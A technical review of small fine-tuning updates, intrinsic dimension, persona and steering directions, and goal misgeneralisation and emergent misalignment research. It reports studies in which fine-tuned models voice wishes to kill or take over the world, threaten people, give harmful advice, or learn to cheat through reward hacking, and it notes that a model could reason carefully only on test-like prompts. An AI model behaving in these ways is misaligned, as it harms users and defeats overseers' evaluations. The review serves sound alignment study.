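A random subspace contains whatever directions chance provides. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, lets training choose the directions as well. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two small trainable matrices:

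W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a constant. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights. With rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter has 8,000 parameters. It computes one number from the input and adds that multiple of a fixed pattern to the output. A rank of r allows r such patterns.

A rank-1 adapter is often enough for reinforcement learning. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared adapters of rank 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. When Llama-3.1-8B was rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems, a rank-1 adapter with about 3 million parameters matched full fine-tuning. In a larger experiment with a Qwen3 model, adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning had nearly identical learning curves.

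Supervised fine-tuning was more demanding. Adapters of sufficient rank matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets, but low-rank adapters learned more slowly once the data exceeded their capacity. In some settings, large batches also hurt adapters more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. An adapter can therefore have enough parameters to represent a solution and still be harder to train than the full model.

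In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step. Their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition (43.3%), up from 7 (23.3%) before training, and cost about $9 to train and test. One of the fully fine-tuned models they tested also solved 13. Wang and colleagues suggest that the adapter quickly learns the format of reasoning that earns rewards, while the model's knowledge stays in the frozen weights.

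### Thirteen parameters

Even at rank 1, the size of a LoRA adapter depends on the width of the model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this limit with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into separate input and output directions, ranked by strength. TinyLoRA keeps the r strongest and trains only how they mix:

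W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

U and V hold the strongest directions of W, and Σ holds their strengths. The P's are fixed random r × r matrices, with r = 2 in the main experiments. Training sets only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trainable parameter.

They tested this on GSM8K, which has 7,500 mathematical word problems for training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a downloadable model with about 7.6 billion parameters, went through the training set three times and wrote four answers to each problem each time. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. For supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated worked solutions instead.

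| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in what the model has to absorb under each method. A worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, such as its wording, and imitation treats them all as equally important. A reward depends only on whether the answer was correct. Over many samples, features that lead to success are repeatedly rewarded, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

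Another possible reason for the gap is that the worked solutions did not come from the model being trained. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on the model's own outputs might go differently. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide evidence for this in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained a model with a larger adapter by reinforcement learning. A model with a TinyLoRA adapter then wrote its own answers and learned to match the first model's probabilities for every fragment of text. This method provides far more information per answer than a reward does, yet the resulting model earned rewards about 10% higher on mathematics than one trained directly by reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA. So a tiny adapter can use detailed guidance, at least when the guidance concerns text the model wrote itself.

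Morris and colleagues suggest that training just 13 parameters can improve a model's mathematics because the model may already contain the necessary knowledge and need only a change of style, for example towards longer answers. They also warn that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance, and one Llama model barely improved when fewer than five were trained. Thinking Machines used a Llama model for its main mathematics experiments because Qwen's pretraining data make it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

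The size of the gain also depends on how one measures the untrained model. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues trained on harder problems and used a baseline from another team's evaluation, in which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. With 13 trained parameters it scored 91.8%, a gain of less than 4 points. The two evaluations may have prompted or scored the model differently, so part of the 15-point gain could come from a change in the form of the model's answers.

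On harder tests, training only 13 parameters worked less well. Across six mathematics benchmarks, full fine-tuning raised the 7B model's average from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 13 parameters gave two thirds of that improvement, reaching 50.1%, and training 196 reached 53.2%. For a version of the model specialised in mathematics, training 196 parameters gave less than a third of the improvement from full fine-tuning. All of these tests concern mathematics, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to other fields.

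### Does ordinary fine-tuning use few directions?

These experiments show that small updates can work when researchers impose them, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning also makes small updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference training had changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, whereas supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% or more. In two cases, the researchers repeated the training with the unchanged parameters frozen and got almost exactly the same weights.

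But a small share of a large model's parameters can still be billions. In one model with 70 billion parameters, preference training changed only 4.8%, or more than 3 billion. The changes also had nearly full rank, over 99% of the maximum on average, so they were not confined to a low-rank subspace as an adapter's changes are. Rank counts every direction the update uses, however little, so a few directions may still account for most of the change.

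The sparsity is partly an artefact of rounding. Developers commonly store weights in a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, so rounding erases very small changes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate to make such changes large enough to register, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They still found a pattern in where the larger changes occur. Five training runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, of the weights that at least one run in a pair changed, both runs changed 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The paper attributes the pattern to the pretrained model, because the pattern disappeared when the researchers rotated the weights in a way that left the model's outputs unchanged.

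Updates to the same parameters can still point in different directions. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) compares the updates of several models and reports that reinforcement learning moves their parameters in different directions, while supervised fine-tuning moves them along shared main directions. The effects on outputs are also concentrated. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traces the gains from reinforcement learning to large changes in the probabilities of a minority of text fragments.

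Adapters and full fine-tuning can reach similar scores by different routes. *The Path Not Taken* reports that full reinforcement learning mostly avoids the strongest directions of the weight matrices, whereas TinyLoRA works only within the two strongest directions of each matrix. The resulting models can also differ outside the training task. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which low-rank updates preserved more of the original model's knowledge than full fine-tuning did. So a result about a 13-parameter adapter may not apply to a model fully fine-tuned on the same problems.

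### Counting the bits

One clear advantage of training few parameters is that it leaves few possible outcomes. The GSM8K experiment used 7,500 problems, with four answers to each in each of three passes, which gives 90,000 rewards. Each reward only marks an answer right or wrong, so it carries at most one bit, and all the rewards together carry at most 90,000 bits. The actual total is lower because a predictable reward carries less information. If 91% of answers are right, a reward carries only 0.44 bits on average.

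The model's full weights take up about 1.2 × 10¹¹ bits at 16 bits each, over a million times the 90,000 bits that the rewards could supply. In full fine-tuning, the rewards therefore cannot determine most of the final weights, which also depend on pretraining, the algorithm and chance. The 13 parameters take up only 208 bits, so the rewards could in principle supply more than enough information to single out one of their 2²⁰⁸ possible settings.

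Thinking Machines similarly calculates that about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provide at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can easily hold this much. The company also predicts that adapters could reproduce the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a much larger reasoning model whose training used 5.3 million answers.

A small number of possible outcomes also limits overfitting. The bound on new errors given earlier adds a margin to the error on the training examples. For 208 bits, 7,500 problems and 95% confidence, the margin is

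√((208 ln 2 + ln 20) / (2 × 7,500)) ≈ 0.099,

or about 10 percentage points. The next table shows what this guarantees if each model does as well on the training problems as it did in the test. The single-parameter figure of 80% comes from the 4-point gain that Morris and colleagues report for it.

| Trained parameters | Bits | Accuracy | Margin, in points | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
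| 0 | 0 | 76% | 1.4 | 74.6% |
| 1 | 16 | 80% | 3.1 | 76.9% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 9.9 | 81.1% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 29.8 | 65.2% |

The 120-parameter model did better in the test but has a much weaker guarantee. Beyond about 1,350 parameters, the margin exceeds 100 points, so the bound gives no guarantee. Larger adapters may still generalise well, but counting their parameters cannot show it. The margin also depends on the number of training examples. RoBERTa-Large's 207 parameters take up about 3,300 bits, but with only 3,700 examples the margin is 56 points. Aghajanyan and colleagues, who give a rougher version of the bound, stress that it covers only models trained in the subspace. Nobody had shown that ordinary gradient descent stays in such a space.

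The guarantee for GSM8K depends on two further conditions. First, the set of possible models must be fixed without using the 7,500 training problems. If Qwen's pretraining data included these problems, the frozen weights already depend on them, and a high score may partly reflect memorisation. Second, the new problems must come from the same distribution as the training problems, so the guarantee covers only average success on that distribution, which is the weakest sense of "pin down".

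Zhu, Alur and Kang extend such guarantees to much larger training sets of 439,000 to 2.5 million tasks in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Their formula also accounts for randomness in the model's answers. They trained TinyLoRA adapters on a 4-billion-parameter model and rounded each trained number to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracies exceeded the untrained model's accuracies by 9% to 51% and came within 6% to 11% of the accuracies they measured. Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same model was too large for a useful guarantee.

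They note that the bounds fail when the model faces a different kind of task, unless developers have labelled examples of it. If the model is tested on fresh examples that played no part in choosing it, the error margin doesn't depend on the adapter's size. About 150 fresh problems give a 10-point margin, the same as 7,500 training problems give when the adapter has 2²⁰⁸ possible settings. The small update therefore can't replace an ordinary test of one model's average accuracy, but it helps explain why training on so few rewards generalises at all.

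### What a low intrinsic dimension leaves open

The argument from low dimension requires not only good average accuracy but also that the few trainable dimensions leave little room for unintended behaviour. Li and colleagues' definition suggests the opposite. They define intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the solution set, so a low value in a large model means that the solution set has a very high dimension. Their example with ten sums has 1,000 parameters and an intrinsic dimension of 10, so the solutions extend in 990 directions. Nothing in the definition requires these solutions to behave alike on inputs that the training did not cover.

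The reward model that started with weights of 3 for accuracy and 0 for courtesy shows what can go wrong. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits its one example, so the solutions form a line and the intrinsic dimension is 2 − 1 = 1. Training can therefore succeed by adjusting a single number t, which moves the weights from (3, 0) along a fixed direction. Any direction works unless it is parallel to the line of solutions. The intended weights are (1, 1), which give a score of 0 to a rude but accurate answer with features (1, −1).

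| Fixed direction | Weights after training | Score of the rude answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (3, −1) | 4 |
| (1, 1) | (2.5, −0.5) | 3 |
| (−2, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

In each case the feedback fully determines the one trainable number. But the behaviour also depends on the direction, which the developer fixed before training, and the feedback gives no reason to prefer one direction over another. The same holds for an adapter, whose frozen weights and random matrices determine whatever its few trained numbers do not.

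With more weights, restricting training to a random direction can be worse than ordinary gradient descent. If one example constrains a linear model with 1,000 weights, a random direction has on average a thousandth of its squared length along the constraint. Fitting the example therefore typically moves the weights dozens of times as far as the nearest solution, and nearly all of this movement is in directions that the feedback does not constrain. Real adapters seem to behave better than this, given the evidence that they preserve more of the original model, but the linear case shows that adjusting fewer numbers does not necessarily change a model less.

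Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) make the definition rigorous in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They define the intrinsic dimension of a set of solutions as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set with probability 1. For flat sets, this equals D − s. They also prove that adding solutions to a set never raises its intrinsic dimension, even if the added solutions are unwanted.

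Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and two kinds of solution fit the feedback. The intended solutions form a flat set of 500 dimensions, and the shortcut solutions form a flat set of 990. On its own, the intended set has an intrinsic dimension of 500, and the shortcut set has an intrinsic dimension of 10. By Araya and colleagues' theorem, the two sets together have the smaller value, 10. Training in ten random directions would reach a shortcut and, with probability 1, miss every intended solution. An experimenter who looked only at the score would report that the task is easy. A low intrinsic dimension therefore shows that some solution is easy to reach, but not whether it is an intended one.

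The values that researchers measure are even harder to interpret, because they count every setting with 90% of the full score as a solution. Such settings usually remain good enough after a small change in any direction, so they form a set of full dimension, and D − s would be 0 for every task. What the experiments measure depends instead on how large this set looks from the starting point. Suppose that in a space of 1,000 dimensions the good settings fill a ball whose centre is 10 units away from the start. Training in d random directions can typically reach the ball if

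d ≥ 1,000 × (1 − radius² / 100).

With a radius of 9, training needs 190 directions, but with a radius of 9.9 it needs only 20. Training needs fewer directions when the good region surrounds the starting point more closely. This may partly explain why Aghajanyan and colleagues found that further pretraining lowered the number of parameters needed.

By contrast, the strict definition from Araya and colleagues gives every bounded set, including this ball, the full value of 1,000, because a random plane can always miss it. They therefore suggest variants that allow a small probability of missing or count near-solutions. Li and colleagues caution that they measure the solution set's dimension, not its volume. Even a large volume would not show that the settings in it behave the same way on new inputs.

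A small update rules out some unintended behaviours. Storing even one bit about each of the 7,500 GSM8K problems would take 7,500 bits, so a 208-bit update cannot have memorised their answers. The same limit excludes any other behaviour that needs a long list of exceptions, such as that of the poisoned networks Goldstein and colleagues built. However, an unintended behaviour can fit into 208 bits as easily as the intended one if it has a short description in terms of what the model already knows. For example, a model might reason carefully only when a prompt looks like a mathematics test. It would receive the same rewards in the experiment as a model that reasons carefully everywhere, so which behaviour the model learns depends on the inductive bias of training, not on the feedback.

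Morris and colleagues expect that developers will be able to train extremely large models for many tasks with only a few parameters. If so, small updates will also make unintended changes easier, because the method works for any reward that the frozen model can already learn to satisfy.

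## Do a few internal directions govern the behaviours that matter?

Training 13 numbers can change how a model reasons because the frozen weights already contain most of what the change requires. Experiments on a model's internal signals, called activations, suggest something similar, since adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations can make a model flattering, cruel or theatrical on almost any topic. Each such list is a direction in the space of activations, not in the space of parameters, where intrinsic dimension is measured. These experiments are the main evidence for the claim that values themselves are low-dimensional.

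### How researchers find a direction and test it

A model's activations are the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer for each fragment of text. To find a direction for cruelty, researchers have the model write some answers in a cruel role and others in a kind one. They then average the activations over each set and subtract:

v = average activation (cruel) − average activation (kind).

Suppose there are only two numbers and the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 3), so the difference is (3, −2). If the second number tracks the length of an answer and the cruel answers happened to be shorter, v mixes cruelty with brevity. A good contrast keeps everything else constant, which is hard with text. Principal component analysis needs no labels, but researchers must then interpret each component by checking which texts lie at its two ends.

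Both methods find only correlations. To test whether a direction v affects behaviour, researchers change the activation h while the model is writing. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, giving h + αv. Ablation removes the component of h along v, giving h − (h·v)v when v has length 1. Patching replaces a model's activations with those of another model. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and a random vector of the same size has no such effect, the direction can cause the behaviour, though the model may have other ways to produce it.

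These tests do not measure how many directions a behaviour involves, and a difference of averages always yields one. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) analyse a case where safe and unsafe answers differ along r separate directions. The difference of averages is a weighted sum of all r directions, so it recovers a single line in an r-dimensional space. On their measure, the error is √(r − 1), or 2 for five directions, and more data cannot reduce it.

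### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, activation directions for character traits such as sycophancy. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that they used the vectors to monitor and steer traits and to detect changes of character during fine-tuning. The method starts from a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists several such descriptions, including a definition of evil that mentions malice, cruelty and deception. A few sentences are enough to find the vector because the model already represents what these words mean.

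This knowledge comes from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors change most early in training and continue to shift afterwards. The paper also separates evil into four kinds: harm as a means to an end, attacks on people who challenge one's self-image, harm in the name of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. The second and third kinds were rare in the model's evil answers, while harm for pleasure became more common early in training. So the single number that turns "evil" up or down controls a particular mixture of these kinds, which depends on the model's training texts.

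Some traits are linked, so developers may be unable to set each one separately. *PERSONA* (2026) measured the angles between personality vectors and found that some overlap, such as those for nervousness and carelessness. It suggests that these two traits often occur together in the training texts. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) steered pairs of traits at once and found that they could interfere with each other, but only when both were easy to steer. The paper concludes that a map describes traits better than a row of independent sliders. It also shows that a failed search doesn't prove a model lacks a direction, because in some cases its standard method found no usable direction but a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model worked.

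### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues had three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with 1,200 answers per role. For each role that a model played well enough, they averaged the activations, then applied principal component analysis to the averages. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variance among roles.

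The first component was nearly the same in all three models, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bard and ghost at the other. The models' default character, the helpful assistant, was very close to the evaluator end but in the middle range on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues then defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average over all the roles. Steering away from the assistant made the models more likely to claim a human life story or some other identity, and strong steering often produced mystical prose.

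They also used the axis to limit harmful behaviour. When a prompt asked the models to play a harmful character, 65% to 89% of the answers were harmful. Lu and colleagues kept the activations from moving too far from the assistant with the rule

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0),

where v has length 1 and τ is a minimum. If h·v is 2 and τ is 5, the rule adds 3v and so raises h·v to 5. If h·v is already 7, nothing changes. In two of the models, this reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

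Much of the axis seems to exist before any feedback is given. Lu and colleagues took it from fine-tuned models and used it to steer two models that had only been pretrained. Those models then described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Later training apparently builds on the axis and adds associations, such as being an AI.

However, a model's position on the axis only partly predicts how it behaves. Lu and colleagues had a model play a role for one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The correlation between its position in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for 15% to 27% of the variation. The roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. In ordinary chats, all the role components together explained 19% to 34% of the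 variance in activations. The rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the answers.

The number of components also depends on the list of roles, because a kind of character missing from the list adds no variance. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls the evidence for a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, since it comes from one study of smaller open models. Lu and colleagues themselves doubt that a straight line fully captures the assistant character, and suspect that part of it lies in the weights and never appears explicitly in the activations.

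### Four components and ten components

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* relies on the finding that four components reproduce nearly the whole effect of preference training. It comes from Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, who compared a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with its fine-tuned version on 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured the change in

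log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer).

The effect was strongest in the middle layers. At one of these layers, copying the full activations raised the difference by 160.3 on average, and copying only their four largest components raised it by 161.6.

According to the paper's text, these four components account for about 15% of the variance, but its results table gives a "variance ratio" of 0.986. If they do account for 98.6%, we would expect them to reproduce the effect. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from preference training, because Chaudhury describes the fine-tuned model once as trained by supervised fine-tuning and elsewhere as trained by direct preference optimisation. Copying activations the other way, from the original model into the fine-tuned one, changed little. The fine-tuned model therefore does not seem to depend on any single middle layer, although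 copying activations from these layers can transfer the effect to the original model. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers only one pair of models and part of one data set.

Even if the 15% figure is right, the experiment copies more than four numbers. The four directions stay fixed, but the amount of each varies with every fragment of text, so an answer of 100 fragments requires copying 400 numbers. The fine-tuned model's earlier layers have to compute all of these numbers, and the four directions include none of that computation.

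Gulati and Raval (2026) make a similar claim about harmful behaviour in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on 1,500 racially prejudiced answers about photographs of faces. The model also became misaligned on unrelated questions about other images, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Its average misalignment score, which a judge model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 1.4 to 70.7. Gulati and Raval conclude that the misalignment is low-dimensional because ten principal components accounted for 60% to 70% of the variance in the fine-tuned model's activations.

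But the paper analysed the fine-tuned model's activations as a whole, not their differences from the original model's. Activations also reflect a prompt's topic and wording, so the ten components may have little to do with misalignment. The paper's formula also doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose every activation combines a shared part of length 3 with a part of length 1 that varies between prompts. The squared lengths are 9 and 1, so a single component can hold 90% of the total squared length even if the varying parts point in a thousand directions.

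A better test is whether removing a direction also removes the behaviour. Gulati and Raval averaged the difference between the two models' activations to get a single direction, then subtracted a multiple of it from the fine-tuned model's activations. At best, the misalignment score fell to 50.4, undoing 29% of the rise. Further fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered it to 40.8. Removing several directions might work better, but in this model a single direction accounts for only part of the harm.

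### Does safety have directions of its own?

Researchers have found that one direction strongly influences whether a model refuses harmful requests. If safe behaviour as a whole had its own small set of directions, developers could protect those directions during later training. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one.

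They first subtracted each original model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference as candidates. Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. Directions specific to safety should contain a larger share of the update from harmful answers than of the update from mathematics, but the candidates contained about the same share of both. Changes along the candidate directions affected both harmfulness and mathematical performance more than equally large changes along random directions. When a fifth of the training data was harmful and the rest was mathematics, removing the candidate directions from the update reduced both the harm and the gain in mathematics.

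For activations, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the overlap between the main directions that different sets of prompts use. With k₁ and k₂ directions for the two sets, stored as columns of length 1 at right angles in tables Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap is

(sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂).

The overlap is 1 for identical sets of directions and 0 for sets at right angles to each other. Two planes that share a line and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of 0.5, while two random planes in 1,000 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.002. The directions for two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those for mathematics problems. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general ability.

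This does not contradict the steering experiments, because share of variance is a poor measure of importance here too. Suppose activations vary along ten directions with a variance of 100 each, and along an eleventh direction harmful prompts always have the value 1 and harmless prompts −1. With equal numbers of both, the eleventh direction accounts for 1 part in 1,001 of the total variance, so an analysis of the main directions would discard it. Comparing the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts would find it, given enough prompts. The results of Ponkshe and colleagues are therefore compatible with a low-variance direction that signals harm, but they count against the hope that everything a model needs for safe behaviour lies in a region that developers can isolate.

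Wang and colleagues are more optimistic about separating safety from other concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active for any given text. They picked the features that differed most between safe and unsafe answers and initialised a low-rank adapter with those features' directions. The 9-billion-parameter model reached a safety rate of 99.6%, 7.4 points higher than with full fine-tuning, although training changed only 0.19% of the parameters. The directions were evidently a useful starting point, but they may also have functions unrelated to safety.

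### Why width matters

Clear directions may depend on high dimension. *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment* (Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev, 2025) uses emotion as its test concept because some of the smaller models had no safety-trained version. In plots of the final layer's activations along the two main components, prompts about pleasant and unpleasant events formed separate clusters in models with more than 3,000 activation dimensions, but the clusters overlapped in narrower models. Simple linear classifiers also recognised unfamiliar emotions better in models with more than about 2,000 dimensions. However, the wider models also differ from the narrower ones in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

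Teo and colleagues regard a model's width, the number of dimensions in its internal representations, as both a help and a danger. They argue that width gives concepts clearer directions, which let developers monitor or steer a concept but also let anyone with access to the weights steer against the safety training. They support this with a bound, proportional to √(D/N), on how flexibly a linear rule can fit N examples in D dimensions. Compressing part of the model's computation into fewer dimensions made such steering less effective. But with one of their two compression methods, the model could no longer answer many prompts that involved database queries, summaries or mathematics, so width seems to support ordinary abilities as well.

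### Pointing to a concept or describing it

Commenters on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* disagree about what such directions imply about values. One sees the few directions behind emergent misalignment as a sign of simplicity and hopes for "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in others too. Another objects that a direction for goodness, like one for "elephant", only points to a concept the model already has.

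The first commenter then works out where the concept is stored. Each layer multiplies activations by tables of weights. If we choose coordinates so that goodness is the first axis, one more unit of goodness adds the first column of such a table to the result. That column links goodness to everything else the layer computes. In a model with 32 layers, one column of 4,000 16-bit numbers per layer comes to about 2 million bits. Even these columns leave out much of the concept, because the other directions they involve get their meaning from other weights. The activation along the goodness direction sets only how strongly all these weights affect the result.

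The first commenter still expects values to be manageable. The commenter guesses that if we could apply principal component analysis to people's judgements of many actions, fewer than ten components would explain most of the variation, with general goodness as the first. Even if that is right, each component could still be complicated. The opponent adds that even a simple reward can produce complicated values, because what a mind learns depends on its experience as well as its reward. For a language model, that experience is mostly pretraining text. A little feedback can therefore bring out detailed good behaviour, but most of the details will come from the text, and the people who gave the feedback may never have checked them.

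How much feedback a model needs thus depends on what it already represents. Suppose it has a million concepts and the intended behaviour corresponds to one of them. Picking that one takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no judgements would be enough if each ruled out half of the remaining candidates. The table gives a more cautious estimate, based on the earlier bound on new errors. It shows how many independent comparisons guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the error rate on new comparisons is at most 10 percentage points higher than on the feedback.

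| What the feedback has to convey | Bits | Comparisons that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| One of a million existing concepts | 20 | 840 |
| Ten of those concepts | 200 | 7,100 |
| A rule with an arbitrary yes or no for each of 1,000 cases | 1,000 | 35,000 |
| A new concept that takes a million bits to specify | 1,000,000 | 35 million |

Language models are probably closer to the top of the table for familiar virtues and vices. Persona vectors form early in pretraining, and the assistant axis already has a meaning in models that have received no preference feedback. Language models are closer to the bottom for rules that people have never written down, or new situations where familiar concepts give no clear answer.

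Even when a few bits would be enough, the feedback has to contain the right ones. Suppose a model represents both "what helps the user" and "what the rater will approve of". One bit would be enough to choose between them, but it can only come from a comparison in which the rater approves of the less helpful answer.

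## When several behaviours fit the fine-tuning data, which one does the model learn?

Researchers can find out which behaviour a model learns by training it on data designed to fit several known behaviours, then testing it in situations where those behaviours differ.

### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so memorising a route doesn't help. In training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so fetching the coin and going right earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently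 but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for something other than the rewarded goal.

The agent does touch some coins in passing. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports that an agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the first agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

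"Touch the wall" also fitted the training levels. To test whether the agent had learned this or "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. So the agent learned to go right and the critic learned to value the wall, although both learned from the same levels and getting the coin fitted those levels too.

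Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent miss far fewer coins in the tests, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

The remedy was less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a larger and larger region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location was by then often misleading.

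In another maze, the training goal was a yellow line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of the 102 runs where it could reach the gem without crossing the red line. Nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers intended the agent to follow colour or shape, and the training data don't contain that information.

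### From insecure code to general malice

Fine-tuning data for language models can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security holes. As Schreiber and Goldstein recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. Models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on secure code did not do this, so the cause was the security holes rather than training on code in general.

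The examples fit at least two behaviours: writing insecure code while otherwise staying the same, and being malicious in general. Training moved GPT-4o only part of the way towards general malice. About 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for the interesting behaviour they produced, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Other researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in music. Li and colleagues also list a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic, in which reward hacking during reinforcement learning led to broad misalignment. This route matters in practice because it requires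 no harmful examples, only a reward that a model can get by cheating. Both "cheat on this kind of task" and "cheat in general" fit such a reward. Schreiber and Goldstein cite another study, by Taylor and colleagues, in which training on reward hacks also caused broad misalignment, although the data had no harmful content.

Fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns only some models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, twice on secure code and twice on insecure code, and had them complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote that it would end the friendship after training on secure code, but threatened the person with a gun after training on insecure code. On a scale from 0 to 10, its completions were 3.1 points worse after insecure code than after secure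 code in one run, and 4.4 points worse in the other. Only this model and one with 235 billion parameters became significantly misaligned in both runs. Three others did so in one run, which suggests that chance in training also affects which behaviour a model learns.

### How to make a model misbehave in only one field

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examine why models don't just learn the narrow task. They see the original finding as a sign that researchers don't understand language models well enough to predict how fine-tuning will change them.

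Their data came from GPT-4o, which wrote harmless questions on a topic such as medicine and gave each a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. These data sets were much more effective than insecure code at causing broad misalignment, which appeared in all the models they tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. For example, it recommended unnecessary surgery for profit and called men natural leaders.

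They then added good advice in other fields to try to produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but this didn't work. When a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned. General misalignment disappeared only when they diluted the bad advice about 1 to 12, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

What worked was a direct penalty. They trained the model to minimise

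error on the bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model in other fields,

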